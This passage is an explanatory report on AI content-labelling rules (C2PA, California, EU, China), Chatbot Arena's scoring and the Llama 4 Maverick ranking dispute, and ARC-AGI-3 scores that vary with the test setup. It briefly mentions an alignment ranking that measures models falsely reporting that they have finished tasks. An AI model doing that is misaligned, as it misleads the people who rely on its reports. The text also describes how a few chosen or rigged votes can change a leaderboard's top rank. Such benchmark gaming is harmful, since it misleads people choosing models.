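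A C2PA label is called a manifest. It is a signed list of statements about a file, normally stored inside that file. Suppose the tenant's landlord wants to keep the deposit and emails a picture of a burnt kitchen counter. The picture came from an invented image generator, and its manifest includes these fields:

| Field | Content | Matching requirement in California |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest identifier | urn:c2pa:4f1c… | Unique identifier |
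| Action | c2pa.created | Whether the system created or altered the content |
| Software agent | ExamplePaint, version 3.2 | Name and version information |
| Source type | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | None |
| Time stamp | 1 December 2026, 09:14 UTC | Time and date |
| Hash of the image | 6b0d… | None |
| Signed by | Example Labs | Provider's name |

The source type is the standard's term for content made by a trained model, so it identifies the picture as AI-generated. The hash ties the manifest to this picture. If the landlord pasted the manifest into a different photo, the hashes wouldn't match and the check would fail. If the landlord brightened the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, the program could add a second manifest that recorded the edit and referred to the first.

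The version field is optional in the C2PA standard, so a manifest can pass every technical check without it. As with signed text answers, the signature shows who made the statements in the manifest but not whether they are true.

Output from open-weight models is harder to label this way. A signature requires a private key, and a developer that included its key in the download would let anyone sign pictures in its name. So whoever runs the model has to add the signature, and they can choose not to.

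California law places some limits on distributing and modifying such models. From 1 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer any that don't meet the labelling rules. If a developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed a model so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it has done. However, the developer has no duty to look for such changes, so it may never learn that someone has modified a model privately.

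### How labels get lost

A manifest is stored next to the image data, not in the visible picture. When a messaging app shrinks a photo, it may create a new file without the manifest. A screenshot also leaves it out. The tenant would then receive the photo of the burnt counter without a label, but the missing label wouldn't show that the damage was real.

Before California law required platforms to preserve labels, platforms often failed to show them. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA data, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The test was small, using only one video, but the video went through the normal upload process on all eight platforms.

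AB 2713, another California law that Newsom signed on 30 September, sets duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027. It applies to social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), they must check for provenance data and show users whether a file has any, which AI system or camera it came from, and whether it includes a digital signature. Platforms must display the system's name prominently but need not give its version the same prominence. Users must also be able to inspect the rest of the system data, so they should be able to find the version with an extra click if the label contains one.

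Platforms may not knowingly remove this data, where technically feasible. The ban doesn't cover small forums, and large platforms can ignore labels that don't follow a widely adopted standard. It is therefore narrower than the phrase "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" suggests in the summary of the new laws in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

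State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, argued for dropping the visible label because it implies that everything unlabelled is authentic and everything labelled is suspect. His statement appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but the platform notices due in January could create the same impression, because users who get used to seeing an AI notice may well trust a picture that lacks one.

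Becker also acknowledged that some marking methods can't yet withstand compression, file conversion, added noise or deliberate forgery. The requirement that a label be extremely difficult to remove is therefore partly an aspiration, at least when the label is only a manifest.

Text loses its label even more easily, because copying an answer from a chat window into an email normally copies only the characters. C2PA has long supported PDF files, and version 2.3 of its standard added a way to attach a manifest to plain text as a string of invisible characters. These characters can survive copying, but the manifest is lost if a program deletes unusual characters or someone retypes the text.

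### The European Union's duty to mark AI content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text, in a machine-readable way, as generated or manipulated by AI. According to Mondaq's summary, the duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. A provider would therefore have to mark a letter its system wrote, but probably not one in which the system only corrected the spelling.

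The duty under the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The EU had amended the act in May, and some systems already on the market got until 2 December, which has now passed, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, many times the total of a year of daily penalties in California.

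Article 50 also requires visible notices in some cases, but these notices don't have to name a model. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) mentions deepfakes, AI-written text on matters of public interest, and chatbots, whose users must know they are dealing with AI.

The Commission's code of practice, published on 10 June, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, the code's two main methods are signed metadata, which is stored with the file, and a watermark that people can't perceive. A watermark is part of the picture or text itself, so it can survive when a platform discards the metadata. Providers can also keep a searchable record of their output, which would let someone match an unlabelled file to its source.

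Under the code, the metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and must include a digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concluded that only C2PA meets these criteria, although the code doesn't name C2PA. A C2PA signature normally identifies the signer, so many European labels will probably reveal the provider even though the basic rule doesn't require it.

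The code doesn't require a model name or version. It encourages signatories to add more detail, but without "privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". A provider that didn't want to disclose which snapshot it was running could call that business-sensitive.

CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that 190 organisations had joined the code. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among those that signed the section for providers. When Google joined, it named C2PA and its own SynthID watermark as relevant tools (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). The signatures show that the largest Western developers accept the code, but not how many of their outputs have a working label. The deadline for older systems passed only this week, so it is too early to judge compliance.

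### China's labels for text, images and sound

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require one label that people can see or hear, such as a note at the start or end of a text, and another hidden in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains a statement that AI generated the content, the service provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The national standard that specifies the format has no field for the model or its version.

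Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users what they find. If a file has no hidden label, but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated or the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must add a notice that the content may be, or is suspected to be, AI-generated. A Chinese reader can therefore see an AI notice on a file that has lost its metadata, but that notice can't identify the provider.

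The three sets of rules give someone tracing a file quite different information:

| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video, text | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| AI was used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider | Yes | Not required, but a signature usually shows it | Name or code |
| Model | Name of the system, which may not be the model | Not required | Not required |
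| Version | "Version information" | Not required | Not required |

Becker told a television station that the California act had created "a global standard", according to Maxwell. All three require providers to disclose that AI was used, but they have little in common on disclosing which model or version made something.

A time stamp can partly make up for a missing version number. If Example Labs' release notes show that it replaced version 3.1 with 3.2 on 1 November, a picture signed in December should come from 3.2, even if the label names only the company. This method fails if the company offers several models at once or moves customers to a new version gradually.

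The legal labels help much less with text. An editor who receives an op-ed by email won't find a California label, because the law doesn't cover text, and copying may have removed the Chinese metadata. A European watermark may remain, but it would identify a developer at most. California requires the provider of the tenant's app to identify the system behind a picture of a kitchen counter, but not the system behind advice about the lease.

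### Privacy and cost

A unique identifier on every image could be used to trace the person who made it. A provider that stores the identifier with the customer's account could look up who created a satirical picture of a politician, and a court might order it to do so. SB 1000 addresses part of this concern by barring the verification tool from displaying personal information unless the person has agreed, after a warning that they can't retract it from copies already in circulation. The provider also can't retain personal information collected from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, beyond what the act strictly requires.

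These limits apply to checking a file, not to the records the provider made when it generated the picture, so a customer who wants to stay anonymous still has to trust the provider's policy on logs. China's measures, by contrast, require some record-keeping. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

A label can leave out who used the model. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic designed its text watermark so that nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. Naming the model and version doesn't identify the user either, because thousands of people may use the same version on the same day. Privacy is therefore a weak argument against naming the model, though it is a good one against unique identifiers.

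Someone who can't speak may use a synthetic voice, which a label would mark as AI-generated, just like a scammer's imitation. California's exception for assistive technology requires the label, from 2029, to also disclose whether the system mainly serves that purpose. This could keep listeners from wrongly suspecting fraud, but it would also suggest to strangers that the speaker has a disability.

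The cost objection became stronger when SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold. A student who puts a small image generator online now has the same basic duties as Google. But a provider can use a qualifying third-party verification tool instead of building its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A free tool that reads C2PA manifests might work for the student, who would still need a way to sign them. About half of the EU code's signatories are small or recently founded companies, according to CADE, which suggests that such companies consider the work manageable, although those that find it too expensive are unlikely to have signed.

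Critics also argued that watermarking text must make the writing worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that this happens only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussions with major providers. Uuk also reported Anthropic's statement that its watermark has no practical effect on quality and, because it adds no tokens, doesn't raise the price.

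A provider that already signs a file with its name and the time could add the model snapshot's name in a few more characters, at almost no cost and without revealing anything about the customer. Neither objection therefore explains why so few labels include a version. However, a provider that named the snapshot could no longer change models without telling anyone.

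## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 ranking

Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known public rankings of AI models, relies on votes from its visitors. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The site later became LMArena, and on 28 January 2026 it became Arena, according to its news page. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

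### How votes become scores

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, shown side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or both being bad. The names appear only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, this means visitors can't judge a model by its reputation. They also can't choose which two models they get.

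Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that met weak opponents would look too good. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sports. It gives every model a score R and predicts each vote from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, A should win 64% of comparisons, because 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56 and 1 / 1.56 is 0.64. A should win 91% with a 400-point lead and only 51.4% with a 10-point lead.

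The software picks the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. If p₁ is the probability that the formula gives to the actual result of the first vote, p₂ to that of the second, and so on, these are the scores that maximise log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tie counts as one win and one loss, while an ordinary win or loss counts double. It also reports that, because only differences between scores matter, the site fixed one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and placed the others relative to it.

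Ratings can compare two models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. That holds only if voters want much the same thing in every pairing. If voters mostly compared A and B on poems, and B and C on computer code, the prediction for A and C could be wrong. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that a single overall rating also hides differences between tasks.

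The site estimates each score's margin of error by repeatedly drawing new sets of votes at random from the recorded ones, recalculating the scores and reporting the range that most of them fall in. For a model that meets equally good opponents, and ignoring ties, about 1,200 votes give a standard error of 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points either way. Halving that interval takes four times as many votes.

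### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When it released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model in April 2025, Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. Testers soon reported that the model they could use elsewhere was noticeably different from the one on the site, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. LMArena then added the public version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) followed the results:

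| | Version ranked at launch | Version released to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Llama-4-Maverick |
| Rank | 2nd | 32nd on 12 April |
| Rank after a correction for style | 5th | Not reported |

The Decoder cautioned that many models on the site had almost the same score, so a 30-place gap may reflect a smaller difference in quality than it suggests. For example, an older Qwen model ranked above Claude Sonnet 3.7, which many people were using at the time.

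On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also promised to change its rules.

Meta had not given the variant a false name. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the label included the word "Experimental" and that the site did not specifically forbid customised models. But readers had no notice that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. Pinning a snapshot would not have helped them, because the snapshot that was scored wasn't available.

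Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality to services that were still setting the model up. Quality does vary between hosts for this reason, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had submitted a different model to Chatbot Arena. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) on 1 May that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

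### Private tests before a release

The experimental Maverick was one of many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta anonymously tested 27 on the main site in March 2025, and another 16 on the site's ranking for models that read images. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

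The study combined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of its researchers worked at Cohere, which develops models that compete in the ranking, as the paper discloses. To identify who made the anonymous models, the researchers collected 5,800 comparisons from the site and repeatedly asked each model who had made it. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some attributions may be mistaken. But in its public reply, the site disputed several other figures in the paper and did not dispute the 27.

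Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules had been public for more than a year. In March 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had publicly described how a company could test an unreleased model under an anonymous label, get the rating privately and withdraw the model. It was less clear from the rules that a company could test dozens of variants. LMArena promised to say so explicitly, and a later version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* does.

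Chatbot Arena also replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as companies such as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge that the site reserved private tests for its favourites. But even if every developer is allowed to submit variants on the same terms, a company that can afford to build 27 of them benefits most.

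### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good, each with a standard error of 10 points. Luck alone will put some scores too high and others too low. The chance that a particular variant comes out more than 20 points too high is only 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 46%. If the company publishes only the best result, that score will on average be about 20 points too high:

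| Equal variants tested | Average error of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 20-point lead normally means that a model wins 53% of comparisons, so few users would notice an error of that size. But it can move a model several places up the ranking when many scores are close together.

Real variants differ in quality, so the best score is partly deserved. If the true quality of the 27 variants has a standard deviation of 15 points, the winner will score about 36 points above the average variant. About 25 of those points will reflect real quality and 11 will be luck. LMArena defended private testing on these grounds, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The argument works if the company then releases that model, but Meta released a different one.

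Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives two incompatible results. The summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text reports a gain of about 50 from 20 variants. LMArena objected, correctly, that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Ten variants would gain 100 points only if their measured scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the margin of error after a normal test.

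LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation behind the table gives about 14 points for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's figure is plausible, and it also confirms that the bias exists.

In a test on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

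LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. They do, and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The reply answers any suggestion of faulty scoring, but not the criticism of selective publication, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Chance would produce a gap as large as the 38 points between the 32B versions only about 3% of the time.

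The site's best answer is that votes keep arriving after a release. Suppose the winning variant's score was 20 points too high after 1,200 test votes. Fresh votes don't share that error, so after 1,200 of them the combined score would be about 10 points too high, and after 3,600 about 5. For companies that had tested more than 10 models at once, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In this example, the score would still be about 7.5 points too high at that stage. Press releases and news reports, however, usually quote the launch-day score.

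### Who gets the prompts and votes

The site doesn't show all models equally often. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons. The highest share was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them. The formula can correct for this, so appearing more often doesn't by itself earn a model points, but it does make the model's score more precise and give its developer more data.

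A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model. If a third party hosts the model, the developer must use public data or request a sample of up to 20%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They estimated that another 41 models, whose developers had released more than the weights, together received 8.9%.

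LMArena called the last figure a serious undercount and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. Adding the paper's two categories gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. By either count, closed models received about three fifths of the data.

The data is useful partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain from the data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion weights. Each copy got the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of its examples came from the site. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

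| Share of training examples from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112%, the paper's headline figure, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result can't establish what would happen in the live ranking. This is a fair criticism of the headline figure. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely follow the site's (a correlation of 98.6%), but that correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on the site's prompts. The experiment does show that a developer can improve a model's performance on this kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable, though no outsider knows how much any company has done so.

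Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned from earlier visitors, who may have asked about different things. In a simulation with four models, the order of all four changed when one was retired halfway through while users moved from one kind of task to another. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly, which lets readers see which scores are old but doesn't update them.

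### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues found that removing as few as two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top model. Without those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview moved from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. It had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such losses count heavily because each vote moves a score in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning and it loses, the difference is 0.95. A loss to an equal opponent, with a predicted chance of 50%, has a difference of only 0.5. The same search on other sets of human votes gave these results:

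| Ranking | Votes in the set | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 |

MT-bench was the most stable even though it had the fewest votes. Huang and colleagues think this may be because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, so close contests for first place are less likely.

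These searches look for the most damaging votes, and losing a few votes at random would rarely matter. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that random changes barely affected the overall order, but reversing three well-chosen votes in the same Chatbot Arena data was enough to change first place. Meeting a stricter criterion, that the challenger's whole confidence interval lie above its rival's, took about 13 times as many changes on average. The two GPT-4 models were close to a tie, and readers should treat any models with overlapping intervals as nearly tied instead of relying on their listed order.

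Someone who wants to cheat has to know which model wrote each anonymous answer. Style often reveals this, as the classifiers that recognise models from their text show, and a voter can also ask the model for its name. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks. The site's defences include checks for bots, limits on votes from one internet address and a search for suspicious voting patterns. In another study they cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones, such as careless voters might cast, moved models by up to five places.

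### When voters reward style

Honest voters can also prefer an answer for its presentation. Suppose that, between two equally good models, the one that writes longer answers wins 60% of the time. The formula turns that into a lead of about 70 points. Style control tries to remove such an advantage. In simplified form, it adds a term s to the prediction for the difference in length and formatting between the two answers:

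P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s) / 400))

The software uses all the votes to estimate how much each feature of style affects them, and the scores R then reflect what style doesn't explain. In this example, s would be 70 when A writes the longer answer, and the two models would get the same score.

The correction moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. Most of the distance to 32nd place therefore came from something the correction didn't capture, such as the tone of the answers or real differences in their content. Style control can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it contains a step the other left out, but the formula treats the extra length the same as padding.

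The ranking also depends on what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues report a limit of 12,000 characters per prompt, so nobody could test a model on a long contract. This mattered for Llama 4, because in a reading comprehension test with about 120,000 tokens of text, Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Visitors may also reward a helpful manner without checking the facts, according to *Who Defines "Best"?*. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that their standards also rise over time. That need not change the order, since voters apply the higher standard to both answers they compare.

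### Arena's rules and finances in late 2026

The current rules address the Llama 4 case directly. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the ranking includes only models that the public can use. A company can get a preliminary score up to two weeks before a general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. The rules don't describe how Arena would check for differences, so they depend largely on the company's word.

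Several other criticisms have led to changes. Arena keeps a public list of retired models, has published its ranking code, and since July 2025 has published a log of changes to its methods. It marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release. This rule covers more models than LMArena's 2025 promise did, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

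Arena has not accepted the paper's main recommendations, which were to publish the score of every variant and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Companies may still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want. Arena also still shares conversations with companies to help them improve their models.

In April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also let a company choose a system prompt for a publicly released model. A customer who used the same model without that prompt could get answers in a very different style. By October, Arena had removed the sentence allowing companies to choose a prompt, but the rules didn't prohibit the practice.

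In *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, LMArena reported raising $150 million in January 2026 and collecting 50 million votes on text, images, video, search and web development. It raised another $200 million that October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round.

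Arena added an alignment ranking in October to its separate rankings for different kinds of work. The new ranking is based on how often models do things the user didn't ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. In the preliminary table, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and "Claude Fable" was ninth. IT之家 didn't specify which version of Fable this was, and both Fable 5 and 5.1 existed by then.

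Arena's income comes from selling detailed analyses of its votes to AI developers and other companies, a service it began in September 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Some of the customers are companies whose models Arena ranks, which is a conflict of interest for a company that presents itself as a neutral third party, though not evidence that anyone has paid for a better rank. One of the eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) raised a similar concern about who controls leaderboards. All eight doubted that leaderboards were trustworthy but still used them as a rough guide.

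The study by Oyarhoseini and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent audit in 2026, but its main data came from 2024 and it examined only public votes. Arena encourages such work, and outsiders can use its published code to recalculate scores from the share of votes it releases. They can't check private testing this way. Singh and colleagues found that the site had removed private comparisons from its public data, so an auditor would need Arena's own records to learn how many variants a company had tried before it published a score.

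## GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores and the choice of a model for a task

A benchmark with a fixed scoring rule doesn't depend on voters' taste, but a model's score can still vary widely with the test setup. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79% for Fable 5.2 in November, which would also have put it first.

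The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the benchmark. These are the scores of four leading models on its hidden games:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results list, which gives one score per model without naming the setup. The list gives the adapted score for the other three models, so Fable 5.2's figure is probably an adapted score too. If so, Fable 5.2 drops from first place to third. The adapted scores also do little to distinguish these models, because all four are within 2.5 points of a perfect score.

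### What the two setups change

In each game the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it can take, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline, the median number among people who completed that level. A model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%, presumably because many people needed more actions or never finished.

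ARC Prize's testing policy describes both setups. The standard setup uses the same minimal interface for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

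If a model works out on move 12 that a blue button lengthens a bridge, that reasoning is still available on move 13 with the adapted setup. With the standard setup, it is available only if the model wrote it down.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced GPT-5.6 Sol's very low score to two problems in the official software of the time. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 grids, so a model could lose the record of its first moves quite early in a long game. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

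ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a dispute over whether the interface was neutral, since ARC Prize may have used an older style of API that lacked some features of Claude's API. If so, the supposedly uniform interface put some companies' models at a disadvantage.

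By September ARC Prize had decided to publish both scores. It explained in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard score compares models under identical conditions, and the adapted score measures how well a model performs with its developer's own tools. The adapted score is more relevant to a company that builds directly on OpenAI's API with both settings on. A company that sends all its requests through one common interface, so that it can change supplier easily, may get performance closer to the standard score.

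### Effort, cost and a misleading comparison

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six effort levels on each setup:

| Effort level | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
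| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Effort level affects the score greatly on the standard setup but hardly at all on the adapted one. Low effort cost more than higher effort on both, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer requests to finish it. Higher effort may not save money on other work. For example, if a model answers a question about a lease in one step, thinking longer can't reduce the number of requests.

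Small differences in the table mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. GPT-6 Astra may not really be better at high effort than at max. Its score at low effort, half of what it got with no reasoning, may also be partly chance. The testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all of these runs cost more.

Near the start of its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning the setup there. ARC Prize published the 62.7% score on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. OpenAI's previous official score was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, on the standard setup. Anyone who compared 99.9% with that score would have concluded that the new model scored 13 times as high. On the standard setup, it scored eight times as high, still a huge improvement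 in two months.

### Software from third parties

Other developers have raised scores by at least as much as OpenAI's two settings did. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, software that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing the model's weights.

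Part of that gain comes from a second attempt. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at extra high effort, then reran at max effort any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. They disclose this rule, and nothing suggests it explains most of an 82-point gain. But keeping the better score inflates the result, just as publishing the best of several variants inflates a model's score on Chatbot Arena. Customers also can't apply this rule, because they don't get a score after each answer to tell them which ones to rerun.

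Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for its agent software, Strands. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands and 30.16% on the official setup. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the 30.16% comes from ARC Prize's hidden games, which outside developers can't normally use.

A system with a much smaller budget scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, took an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, removed parts of it, and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight. The model ran offline on one graphics card for nine hours. Its software made it try short sequences of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

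That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but the two systems played different sets of games and used different software, so the figures don't show that the Qwen model is better. They do show that a buyer who compares only the models may be overlooking the more important part, the software. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design, training and serving choices.

### How an average hides a reversal

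Even when two models have the same setup, one overall score can point to the wrong choice. Suppose the maker of the tenant's app needs a model for three tasks. The scores are invented:

| | Explaining clauses | Summarising leases | Calculating deposits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 76.7 |
| Model B | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75.0 |

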